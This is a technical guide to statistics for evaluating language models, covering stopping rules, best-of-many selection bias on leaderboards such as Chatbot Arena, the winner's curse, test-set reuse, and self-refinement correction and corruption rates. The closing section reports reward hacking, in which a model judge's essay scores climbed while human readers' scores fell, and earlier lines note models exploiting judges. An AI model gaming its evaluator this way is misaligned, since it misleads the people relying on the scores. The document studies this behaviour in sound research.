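### Choosing a rule by purpose

| Purpose | Where to spend the next attempt | When to stop |
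|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | On the same items for every model, with repeats if the answers vary a lot | When a sequential test separates the models, or shows that the gap is too small to matter |
| Estimating an average | On new items in random order, after a pilot with two or three attempts at each | When the interval is narrower than a width set beforehand |
| Detecting a rare ability | On items the model has always failed, especially those similar to items where it has succeeded | At the first confirmed success, or after enough attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one |

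To rank models, a tester should average each model's attempts instead of taking its best run. When looking for a rare ability, the tester has to decide beforehand how rare it can be and still be worth finding, because that determines how many attempts are needed.

A test of dangerous abilities often needs both an estimate of the model's average success rate and a search for rare successes. Suppose the average is precise enough after 400 of 2,000 planned attempts. The tester can record it and use the remaining 1,600 on items the model has failed every time. Those later attempts should not be included in the average without a correction, because the tester chose the items based on earlier results.

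## Reporting a result when many runs or versions were tried

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, runs the same benchmark on each and publishes the highest score. On average, that score overstates the version's performance, because the developer chose it for being high. This is true even if the developer ran every test to its planned end and each score is an unbiased estimate for its own version.

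### How much the best score overstates

If all ten versions have a true score of 70%, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 2 percentage points, the best one will average about 73.1%. In general,

expected excess = m(k) × σ

where σ is the standard error, k is the number of versions and m(k) is the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.51 for 100. The first few tries therefore do much of the damage.

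An ordinary error bar gives little protection against overstating a result when only the best of several scores is reported. A 95% interval around a single score lies entirely above the true value 2.5% of the time. For the best of ten independent scores, this happens 22% of the time (1 − 0.975^10).

Versions of one model rarely have independent errors, however. If the benchmark happens to contain many questions that suit the model, all ten scores rise together, which gives the developer no lucky version to pick. When every pair of versions has errors with correlation ρ, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With a standard error of 2 points, the best score is too high by this many points on average:

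| Versions tried | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

In practice, versions also differ in quality, so picking the best one brings some real improvement. If true scores vary between versions with a standard deviation of 2 points, and independent noise adds another standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer of ten will on average score about 4.4 points above the average version, with half of that gap due to real improvement and half to luck.

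In a safety test, a lower harm rate looks better. If ten chatbots with a true harm rate of 5% each answer 100 prompts, the one that looks safest will produce only about two harmful outputs on average.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies were testing several unreleased models there and publishing only the score of the one they released. Between January and March 2025, the researchers traced ten privately tested models to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that interpret images.

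The researchers simulated how much a company could gain this way. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 variants in their main text. By the formula above, the first figure implies that the variants' ratings have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second implies about 27.

They also ran an experiment on the site itself. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they submitted two identical copies of one of its models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

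LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily, and that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. The second point is correct. Each copy's rating had a standard error of about 11 points, so a gap of 17 or more would occur by chance about one time in four. But a company can exploit noise of that size, because the higher of two such ratings is about 6 points too high on average.

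LMArena itself estimates that a company that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and that the gain fades as new users vote on the released model. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes gains from luck with real differences between variants. LMArena considers helping a company find its best model part of a benchmark's job.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* supports the leaderboard operators' view of how much luck matters. It estimates that picking the best of 27 variants adds 45 points when models have a median of 163 votes, but only 10 points when the median is 3,464, as it is when models join the leaderboard. Ten points can still move a model past a few rivals where ratings are close.

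New votes can't correct a model's leaderboard rating if people are voting on a different model from the one the public gets. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that the Llama 4 model they had listed was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. A model tuned to please voters would keep its high rating however many votes came in.

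The site has since changed its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows every provider to test several unreleased variants, as capacity permits, and marks the winner's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. If a provider lists a model early and then releases a different one, the site removes the listed model until it can test the released version. The site still shares the results of unreleased variants only with the provider. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing, for example at three variants at a time. The current rules remove most of the luck from the published score, but readers still can't find out how many variants a company tried.

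### How many hidden versions a lead can survive

A reader who doesn't know the number of tries can calculate how many would undermine the result. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) do this for one model's lead over another. They divide the lead by its standard error to get z. If the company behind the leading model tested only one version, a z above 1.64 supports the lead, because two equally good models would produce a z that high only 5% of the time. Yang and Chen then suppose that the company tested k versions, none better than the rival, and calculate the probability that the best of them would lead by at least the published margin. If this probability is 5% or less, the lead is still supported even if the company tried k versions.

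How many hidden versions a claim can have behind it and still be supported depends on how strongly their scores are correlated. Outsiders don't know that correlation, so the method produces a curve instead of a single number. On the first edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks, the top claim had a z of 2.61. It would still be supported with 17 hidden versions if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56. With 27, the number Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, the correlation would have to be at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. The third-place claim, with a z of 1.81, loses its support if the company tried just three versions.

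Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that one model was better than a neighbouring model from another provider. For 391 of them, z was too low to support the claim even if the company had tested only one version. The median z was 0.17. The benchmark has too few questions to tell the neighbouring models apart, so this doesn't show that they are equally good.

The correlation is also easy to get wrong. For five versions of a small Qwen model tested on two benchmarks, it was about 0.90 across all the questions but only 0.46 for the combined score. The leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, so GSM8K, which has only 1,319 questions against 14,042 for MMLU, supplied about 91% of the noise in the combined score. The versions' results on GSM8K had a correlation of only 0.40. In the ten-version example, a correlation of 0.46 instead of 0.90 would raise the expected excess from 1.0 to 2.3 points.

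Even the correlation of 0.46 depends on treating questions as independent. When the researchers treated each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a single unit, the correlation rose to 0.92. A company that wants credit for closely related versions should measure the correlation on the score it publishes and say which units it treated as independent.

### Correcting the score at the top of a leaderboard

A leaderboard has the same problem even if every company submits only one model and hides nothing. Sorting the models by score tends to put the lucky ones near the top, so the leader's score is too high on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

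Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the excess with a bootstrap, a method that treats the benchmark's own tasks as a population and draws new samples from it. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which they compared 173 models. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on this sample.
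2. Take the model that comes first, and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a smaller sample is noisier than the full benchmark.

The samples are deliberately smaller than the 500 tasks an ordinary bootstrap would draw. Samples of 500 would tend to make small gaps between the leading models look real, although those gaps are partly luck. With fewer tasks, the noise is large compared with the gaps, so closely ranked models change places more often. Each sample uses the same tasks for every model, which preserves the correlation between their results.

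In a snapshot from February 2026, two models tied for first place at 79.2%. The correction lowered both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. Companies broke the SWE-bench Verified record 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

The samples also show how uncertain the order is. With ties split, the two leading models came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-placed model in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues give each model a range of ranks that covers 80% of the samples, and group models whose ranges all share at least one rank. This puts 13 of the 173 models in the top tier, or 29 if the ranges cover 99% of the samples.

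To test the correction, the researchers split each of 14 benchmarks in half many times, picked a winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner scored an average of 2.38 points lower on the second half. After the correction, the average error was 0.73 points. The adjustments to the full leaderboards ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Halving the amount by which a winner's score is inflated takes about four times as many tasks.

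This correction covers only the models on the leaderboard. If a company picked its entry from 27 hidden versions, that choice could have inflated the winner's score further, and the bootstrap has no data to estimate by how much. The bootstrap can also overcorrect when the real gaps between models are about as large as the noise.

### Prompts and judges as extra tries

A developer with only one model can still make many tries by changing the instructions it receives. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested the effect of such changes on six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching and comparing documents. They used language models to generate about 40 reasonable prompts for each of 11 datasets. One model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six, including the one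 originally last, could come first if it used its best prompts and the others used their worst.

The first comparison could easily happen by accident if a developer reports whichever prompt worked best during development. The second is an upper limit, since companies don't choose their rivals' prompts on a public leaderboard. Most of the models' published scores were above the median for their prompts, but some were well below it.

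Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that trying a few prompts could improve performance by up to ten percentage points, and users can often benefit from the better prompt too. But a developer is wrong to choose a prompt by its score on the test questions and then report that score as if the prompt had been fixed beforehand.

When a language model marks the answers, the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions provide further tries. In the Chatbot Arena data, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* estimates how much a company would gain by publishing the best of 27 results under three ways of choosing a winner:

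| Who decides each comparison | Gain at a median of 163 comparisons per model | Projected gain at 3,464 |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 points | 10 points |
| One judge with one prompt | 56 points | 41 points |
| Average of three judges and five prompts | 32 points | 7 points |

More comparisons reduce random error in human votes but do little to correct a judge's bias towards one company's style. A developer can therefore gain a lot by choosing the judge after seeing the scores, even on a very large benchmark. Fixing the judge and its prompt in advance prevents this, and averaging several judges reduces the possible gain.

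### Reusing a test set after seeing the scores

In the examples so far, the developer could have listed all the versions before testing any of them. More often, developers look at a score, change the model and test again on the same questions. Each new version then depends on the earlier scores, and the model can gradually adapt to the test set even if nobody trains it on the answers.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how much repeated submissions can inflate a score. Suppose a competition has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. A contestant submits 400 lists of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The best single list should score about 52% and the majority vote about 57%, although the vote would be right only half the time on new questions. Each score gives a little information about the hidden answers, and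 the vote combines it.

An analyst can do this without meaning to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated data with 10,000 variables and random labels, so no method could predict the labels more than half the time. The analyst had 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 held out for testing, and kept variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets. A classifier combining the best 500 appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the held-out set.

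Both papers propose limiting what each test reveals. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. After k submissions on n questions, an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), while the Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the cube root of log(kn)/n. Thresholdout, the method from Dwork and colleagues, compares a model's results on the training and held-out data. If they are close, the developer sees only the training result. Otherwise, the developer sees the held-out result with random noise added, and each such result uses up part of a fixed budget.

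Ordinary research seems to overfit less than these examples suggest. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real competition with 1,785 submissions, and their Ladder method produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Earlier studies cited in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) found that most improvements on old benchmarks carried over to new test questions. One likely reason is that many researchers only check whether a new version clearly beats the last one, which is roughly the Ladder's rule.

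Automated search is riskier because it can try far more versions and use more detailed feedback. The Claude-based research agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* overfitted when they had access to the validation data. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested programs that automatically improve the prompts and tools around an agent. One of them, GEPA, made strong gains on the tasks it had tuned for, but its changes helped little on new tasks or even made results worse. Evidence that human researchers rarely overfit a benchmark is therefore not enough reason to trust a score that an agent reached after thousands of attempts.

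### What to publish

A developer who tried many versions should publish the number of tries, all the scores, and the chosen version's result on a new test with questions that were not used to choose it.

The count should include abandoned versions and any prompts, judges or settings that the developer tried while looking at the scores. Yang and Chen also want leaderboard operators to ask how the developer chose the set of candidates, because their curves apply only if the set was fixed before any benchmark results came in. If the developer made later versions in response to earlier scores, the count alone understates the problem. Readers can see how much the versions varied from the full list of scores, and with results for each question they can calculate the correlation instead of guessing it.

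The new test matters most because it needs no assumptions about how the developer searched. Take ten versions with a true score of 70%, each tested on 500 questions. The best will score about 73%, but on 500 new questions it will average 70%. A good report might read:

"We tested ten versions on 500 questions, and they scored between 67% and 73%. We chose the highest-scoring version and ran it once on 500 new questions, where it scored 70.4% (95% interval 66.4% to 74.4%)."

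The developer should report the second score as the headline figure, even if it is disappointing. If they then test the runner-up on the same new questions and report the better of the two scores, they are selecting again, and the reported score will be up to about 1.2 points too high on average.

When new questions are scarce, the developer can reserve some before testing begins. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get more use from them after a search for better prompts. The developer fixes a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splits the reserved questions in two, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. In the paper's experiments, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

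However, their default setting weights the candidates almost equally. A prompt that scores 80% gets only about 11% more weight than one that scores 70%, so the result is close to the average for the whole shortlist. A developer who plans to release only the best prompt should choose it using one part of the questions and report its score on the rest.

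## Choosing the number of self-refinement rounds

In each round of self-refinement, the model can correct a wrong answer or replace a right one with a wrong one, so extra rounds sometimes make the results worse. A developer can measure how often each happens in a single round and use the two rates to estimate how many rounds are worth running.

### Correction and corruption rates

The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right. The corruption rate, g, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a share p of the answers is right before a round, the share afterwards is

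p(1 − g) + (1 − p)c

Suppose a model starts at 60% accuracy, and a round of self-refinement corrects 30% of its wrong answers (c = 0.30) and spoils 5% of its right ones (g = 0.05). Of every 100 answers, 60 are right at first and 57 are still right after one round. The model also corrects 12 of the 40 wrong answers, which raises its accuracy to 69%. A model that starts at 90% with the same two rates drops to 88.5%, because it corrects only 3 answers in every 100 and spoils an average of 4.5.

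| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 60% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 74.9% | 78.7% | 81.1% | 82.7% | 85.4% |
| Starting at 90% | 90.0% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 86.5% | 86.2% | 85.8% |

Both rows approach an accuracy of c/(c + g), which is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. At that accuracy, the model changes 4.3% of all answers from right to wrong and another 4.3% from wrong to right in each round, so about 9% flip while the score stays the same.

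Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the formula for any number of rounds. With L for the limit c/(c + g), p₀ for the starting accuracy and pₜ for the accuracy after t rounds,

pₜ = L − (1 − c − g)ᵗ (L − p₀)

In the example, 1 − c − g is 0.65, so each round leaves 65% of the distance to the limit. Yang and colleagues estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight models on eight datasets. The predictions were close to the real results. Loops that started from different accuracies also ended at the same level, as the formula implies.

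### Why accurate models have more to lose

A round raises accuracy only if the model fixes more answers than it spoils, which means that (1 − p)c is greater than pg. Rearranged, the break-even condition is

c/g > p/(1 − p)

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, and Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, derived this condition independently. It becomes much harder to meet as the starting accuracy rises, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix:

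| Accuracy before the round | 60% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even ratio of c to g | 1.5 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| Break-even c if g is 5% | 7.5% | 15% | 45% | 95% |

Above about 95.2%, a model with a corruption rate of 5% would lose accuracy even if it fixed every wrong answer.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports two results that differ mainly in the model's starting accuracy. When Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones. When Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it also fixed 35% but spoiled only 5.4%. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose 25.5 percentage points from 17%, while the larger model's fell 1.1 points from 89%. The larger model started with so many right answers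 that spoiling more than about 4.2% of them would outweigh its fixes.

A well-known early result from Huang and colleagues fits the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), GPT-4 reviewed its answers to 200 GSM8K problems without outside feedback, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich worked out which correction and corruption rates are consistent with those totals. Nine answers were wrong at first, so GPT-4 fixed between 0 and 9 of them and spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. The corruption rate was between 4% and 9%, but the correction rate could have been anything from 0 to 100%.

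GPT-4 started with 191 of 200 answers right, so it had only nine errors to fix. Spoiling more than nine right answers would have lowered its score even if it fixed every error. In another test, Huang and colleagues had it revise only the answers they knew to be wrong. Its score rose to 195, so it fixed four of the nine.

### How newer models do

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five newer models revise their answers once without outside feedback. One task was SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Another was BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Their counts give the rates below, and the last column shows where accuracy would settle if those rates stayed the same in later rounds:

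| Model and task | Accuracy before and after | c | g | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6%, 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6%, 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0%, 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH multiple choice | 39.0%, 42.8% | 11% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0%, 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 34% |

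Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its right answers to wrong ones on SAT, but it did so with more than a third of them on BBEH. Its accuracy on BBEH changed by only half a point, although 26% of its answers flipped. Stav and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks mainly to how easily a model can check an answer. They had two other models rate how easy answers are to check in each BBEH subtask, and revision tended to help more on the subtasks rated easier.

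Zhang found less benefit in 29 open-weight models. One revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. Zhang also tried five wordings of the revision request on BoolQ with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it the least, while stronger encouragement to change the answer spoiled more right answers than it fixed wrong ones.

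Detailed outside feedback doesn't guarantee a repair either. In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 200 tasks that require tools. The tasks had seven kinds of rule on average, such as a cap on the number of tool calls. After every step, a program checked the rules and explained any violation to the model. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations. Every other model corrected less than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%.

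These repairs made a large difference to the results. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 34% of the tasks, but only 15% without breaking a rule, so more than half of its successes came after a correction. GPT-5.2 broke fewer rules but was worse at recovering. It completed 25% of the tasks overall and 18% without a violation. Ye and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes overwrote a correct value while fixing another.

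### When the rates change between rounds

The formula assumes that c and g stay the same in every round, but they often change because the model fixes the easy mistakes first. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of fixing half of its wrong answers in each round and can never fix the other half. The correction rate is 30% in the first round. By the second round, unfixable errors make up most of those remaining, so the rate falls to 17%, then to 8% in the third. If the model starts at 60% accuracy and never spoils a right answer, a constant correction rate of 30% predicts 93% accuracy after five rounds. Actual accuracy is 80%, and further rounds barely raise it.

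There is evidence for this kind of mixture in programming. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four benchmarks and found that recovery from a failed program depends overwhelmingly on the task. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models, a DeepSeek model at 94%, fixed only 16.7% of its errors, while the two weaker models fixed 27% and 29%. One likely reason is that a strong model's remaining errors are the hard ones. At the DeepSeek model's accuracy and correction rate, self-correction lowers accuracy if it spoils more than about 1% of the right answers.

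Experiments with several rounds mostly show small gains after the first:

- *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) ran up to five passes and found almost no new information after the first revision.
- *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) ran up to three rounds with two Qwen3 models on six benchmarks. When the loop accepted every revision, the smaller model kept improving, while the larger one peaked at round two. When the loop accepted a revision only if an internal score rose, later rounds added nothing and sometimes did slight harm.
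- Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, report 58.4% accuracy for GPT-4 without correction, then 73.4%, 78.2%, 79.8% and 79.6% with a maximum of one, two, three and four rounds.

The first three gains in *CyberCorrect* are 15.0, 4.8 and 1.6 points. Each is about a third of the one before, which is what constant rates would produce if c and g added up to about two-thirds. A curve that flattens quickly can therefore come from constant high rates or from a core of errors that the model can't fix. The developer has to look at individual answers to tell which. After the curve flattens, many answers keep flipping if the rates are constant, but few answers change if only hard errors remain.

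The rates also depend on what the model is given. Yang and colleagues assume it receives only its latest answer, so their formula may not hold for a loop that gives it the whole history. Reitich had a small model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them when it was given only the task and its own program, and 100 when it was also given another model's attempt.

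Changing the mix of tasks can also cause prediction errors. In another of Reitich's experiments, a single pair of rates predicted accuracy to within one percentage point on the original mix of arithmetic problems. When Reitich used only problems of one complexity level, the average error was 7 points. Separate rates for each level reduced the average error to 4 points.

### When another round is worth its cost

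If each round costs money, it pays to stop before accuracy reaches its limit. For the model that starts at 60%, the first four rounds add 9.0, 5.9, 3.8 and 2.5 points. If a right answer is worth 20 cents and a round costs one cent, a round has to add at least 5 points to pay for itself, so the developer should stop after the second round.

Spoiling a right answer may do more harm than fixing a wrong one does good, for example when the revision breaks software that customers already use. If the harm is twice as large as the benefit, the break-even accuracy becomes c/(c + 2g), which lowers it from 86% to 75% in the example. Zhang gives a formula that includes both the extra harm and the cost of a round, but tested it only with harm and benefit weighted equally and the cost set to zero.

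This calculation gives every question the same number of rounds. A developer can do better if each version gets a score, as in the programming loop of Hammar and colleagues, which scores every program by running tests. Let x be the best score after t rounds, w(x) what that version is worth, k the cost of a round and x′ the best score after one more round. The value of the loop at that point satisfies the Bellman equation:

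Vₜ(x) = max{ w(x), −k + E[Vₜ₊₁(x′)] }

The first term in the brackets is the value of stopping now. The second is the average value of paying for another round and then choosing again whether to stop. The loop should stop when the first term is at least as large as the second. The loop has to stop after the last permitted round, so V equals w there.

In their data, the expected improvement from a round shrank as the score rose. The score also never falls, because the loop keeps the best version so far. So once the expected improvement is too small to justify running another round, it will be too small for every later round as well. The optimal rule is therefore to stop as soon as the score reaches a fixed threshold, however many rounds are left.

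The threshold is the score at which the expected gain from another round equals the round's cost. Suppose a round costs one cent and on average closes a fifth of the gap between the current score and a perfect score of 1. If a program's value is proportional to its score and a perfect program is worth one dollar, the threshold is 0.95. If a perfect program is worth ten cents, the threshold is 0.5, and at five cents or less, no revision is worth more than it costs.

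Hammar and colleagues estimated the improvement curves by running three models for ten rounds on 50 tasks from EffiBench, a benchmark for efficient code. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost rose by about the same amount every round. They tested their thresholds on 50 other tasks, with three models and four assumed values for a good program. In all 12 combinations, the threshold rule had a higher average value after costs than fixed counts of one to six rounds and an earlier adaptive method. The best fixed count depended on how much a good program was worth.

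These results depend on the external score and on the loop keeping its best version. If a revision makes the program worse, the developer loses one cent and goes back to the earlier version, so the corruption rate as measured by the tests is zero. A model revising a legal argument without a reliable score lacks this protection, and the EffiBench results are not evidence that it should also get three or four rounds. Even with a score, the protection depends on the quality of the scoring, since a model can also raise its score by exploiting the judge.

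### Comparing common stopping rules

The simplest rule is to run a fixed number of rounds, which the developer can choose from measured rates. This makes costs predictable, but answers that were right from the start get as many rounds as those that need work. Another common rule is to stop when the model rates its own answer satisfactory.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping*, compared these rules using one DeepSeek model and 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. BBH is a mixed set of reasoning problems, and MATH contains competition problems. The average number of generations includes the first answer:

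| Rule | Average generations | BBH | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first answer | 1.00 | 73.8% | 93.6% | 26.2% |
| Always generate three versions | 3.00 | 71.2% | 97.0% | 36.8% |
| Stop when the model confirms its answer, or after three | 2.15 | 74.0% | 97.8% | 40.4% |
| Take the majority of three independent answers | 3.00 | 74.5% | 96.8% | 35.6% |

Revision clearly helped on MATH and made no measurable difference on BBH. With 500 questions, the differences between the two revision loops are small enough to be noise. The reduction in tokens (words or pieces of words) is more certain. Stopping on confirmation used about 1,050 tokens per question, compared with 2,650 for always producing three versions.

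The model's confirmation was weak evidence that an answer was right. At the first check on BBH, the model confirmed 84% of its answers, including 92% of the right ones and 62% of the wrong ones. Of the confirmed answers, 81% were right, compared with 74% of all answers. The loop never revises a confirmed answer, and 16% of all answers were wrong but confirmed, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 84% even if every later revision had succeeded.

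Yu and colleagues also asked the model to state its confidence as a number and stopped refining once this reached a threshold. They tested thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on 100 BBH questions, and all four stopped the loop after the first answer on every question. A developer who wants to use stated confidence should first check that it varies and that low-confidence answers are wrong more often.

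Confidence can still help when combined with other signals. *CyberCorrect* combines the model's stated confidence with the agreement between five separate solutions and a check of each reasoning step. Its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 76.3% when Wu and colleagues removed the confidence signal.

Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether a model should revise its first answer, based on that answer and measures of the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and revising selectively lost that entire gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't show that every classifier was tested on separate data.

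The best-supported rule is to stop when an external test passes. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction works well where reliable external feedback is available, and found no earlier work showing that prompted self-feedback succeeds in general. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, telling models whether their first answer was right raised all five models' accuracy by 1.1 to 7.4 points over unaided reflection. The questions had four options, so a correction rate near 33% is not evidence of better reasoning, because a model would fix about a third of its errors by dropping its first choice and guessing among the others.

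A perfect test prevents corruption because the loop never revises an answer that passes. With c at 0.30, a model that starts with 60% of its answers right reaches 93% after five rounds, compared with 83% if it revises every answer. An unreliable test can cancel this advantage. Suppose the test passes every right answer but also has an independent 20% chance of passing a wrong answer each time it checks one. The loop then ends with 82% of its answers right, below the 86% that the model would approach by revising every answer indefinitely.

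Tests can also reject good work. *ExeCRE* (2026) found that two earlier methods, which relied on unreliable feedback, needlessly revised many correct programs. With one of these methods, accuracy stayed below the model's original level in every round. *ExeCRE* reduces the problem by discarding tests that come from reference programs with low reliability scores.

A developer with a reliable test should use it to decide when to stop, and keep the best version. Without one, the developer should start with no revision and add a round only if measurements on similar tasks show that it fixes more answers than it spoils. The developer can then save money on later rounds by stopping when the model confirms its own answer, but shouldn't count that confirmation as evidence that the answer is right.

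### What to log

To measure the two rates, the developer needs a sample of tasks with known answers, or another scoring rule that stays the same throughout. For each task and each round, the log should contain:

- the full output and whether it was right
- the result of any test, and the model's confirmation or stated confidence
- the tokens, money and time that the round used
- the version that the loop kept, and whether the output was cut off by a length limit
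- the type of task, so that the developer can calculate separate rates

Average scores are not enough, because very different behaviour can produce the same average. Zhang found that OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, and that no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on BBEH was almost as steady, but a quarter of its answers flipped. The length limit also matters. In Zhang's test of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, about 40% of the revisions reached the limit before the reasoning was complete, so the measured rates describe truncated reasoning.

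The sample also has to contain enough wrong answers to estimate the correction rate. With 200 tasks and a starting accuracy of 90%, only 20 answers are wrong. If the true correction rate is 30%, its estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The standard error for a corruption rate of 5% is only 1.6 points. With those rates, a round lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. The developer needs about 1,300 tasks for a 95% confidence interval around a loss of that size to exclude zero.

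During this trial, the loop should run every task to the maximum number of rounds, even after a stopping rule would have ended it. The developer can then apply each rule to the same logs and compare the accuracy and cost at the round where each rule would have stopped. Choosing the best of several rules this way favours rules that did well by chance, so the developer should test the chosen rule on new tasks before reporting its accuracy.

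## Checking whether a rising or steady score means the output is right

A developer can measure correction and corruption rates only on tasks with known answers. Essays, reports and large programs rarely have known answers, so the developer stops when a judge's score is high enough or the text no longer changes. But a score can rise because the model has found something that the judge rewards and readers dislike, and a text can stop changing while it still contains mistakes.

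### Essays that pleased the judge more than the readers

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, started with 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements. Another copy then rewrote the essay. After five rounds, people with a background in the humanities scored every version using the same rubric, with three people per version. Nobody saw two versions from the same series of rewrites.

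With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed and levelled off well above the readers' scores, which fell in the last round. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure.

The researchers also had the same model score each version separately, without the conversation that had produced it. Those scores stayed close to the readers' scores, so GPT-3.5 went wrong only when it scored the essays within that conversation.

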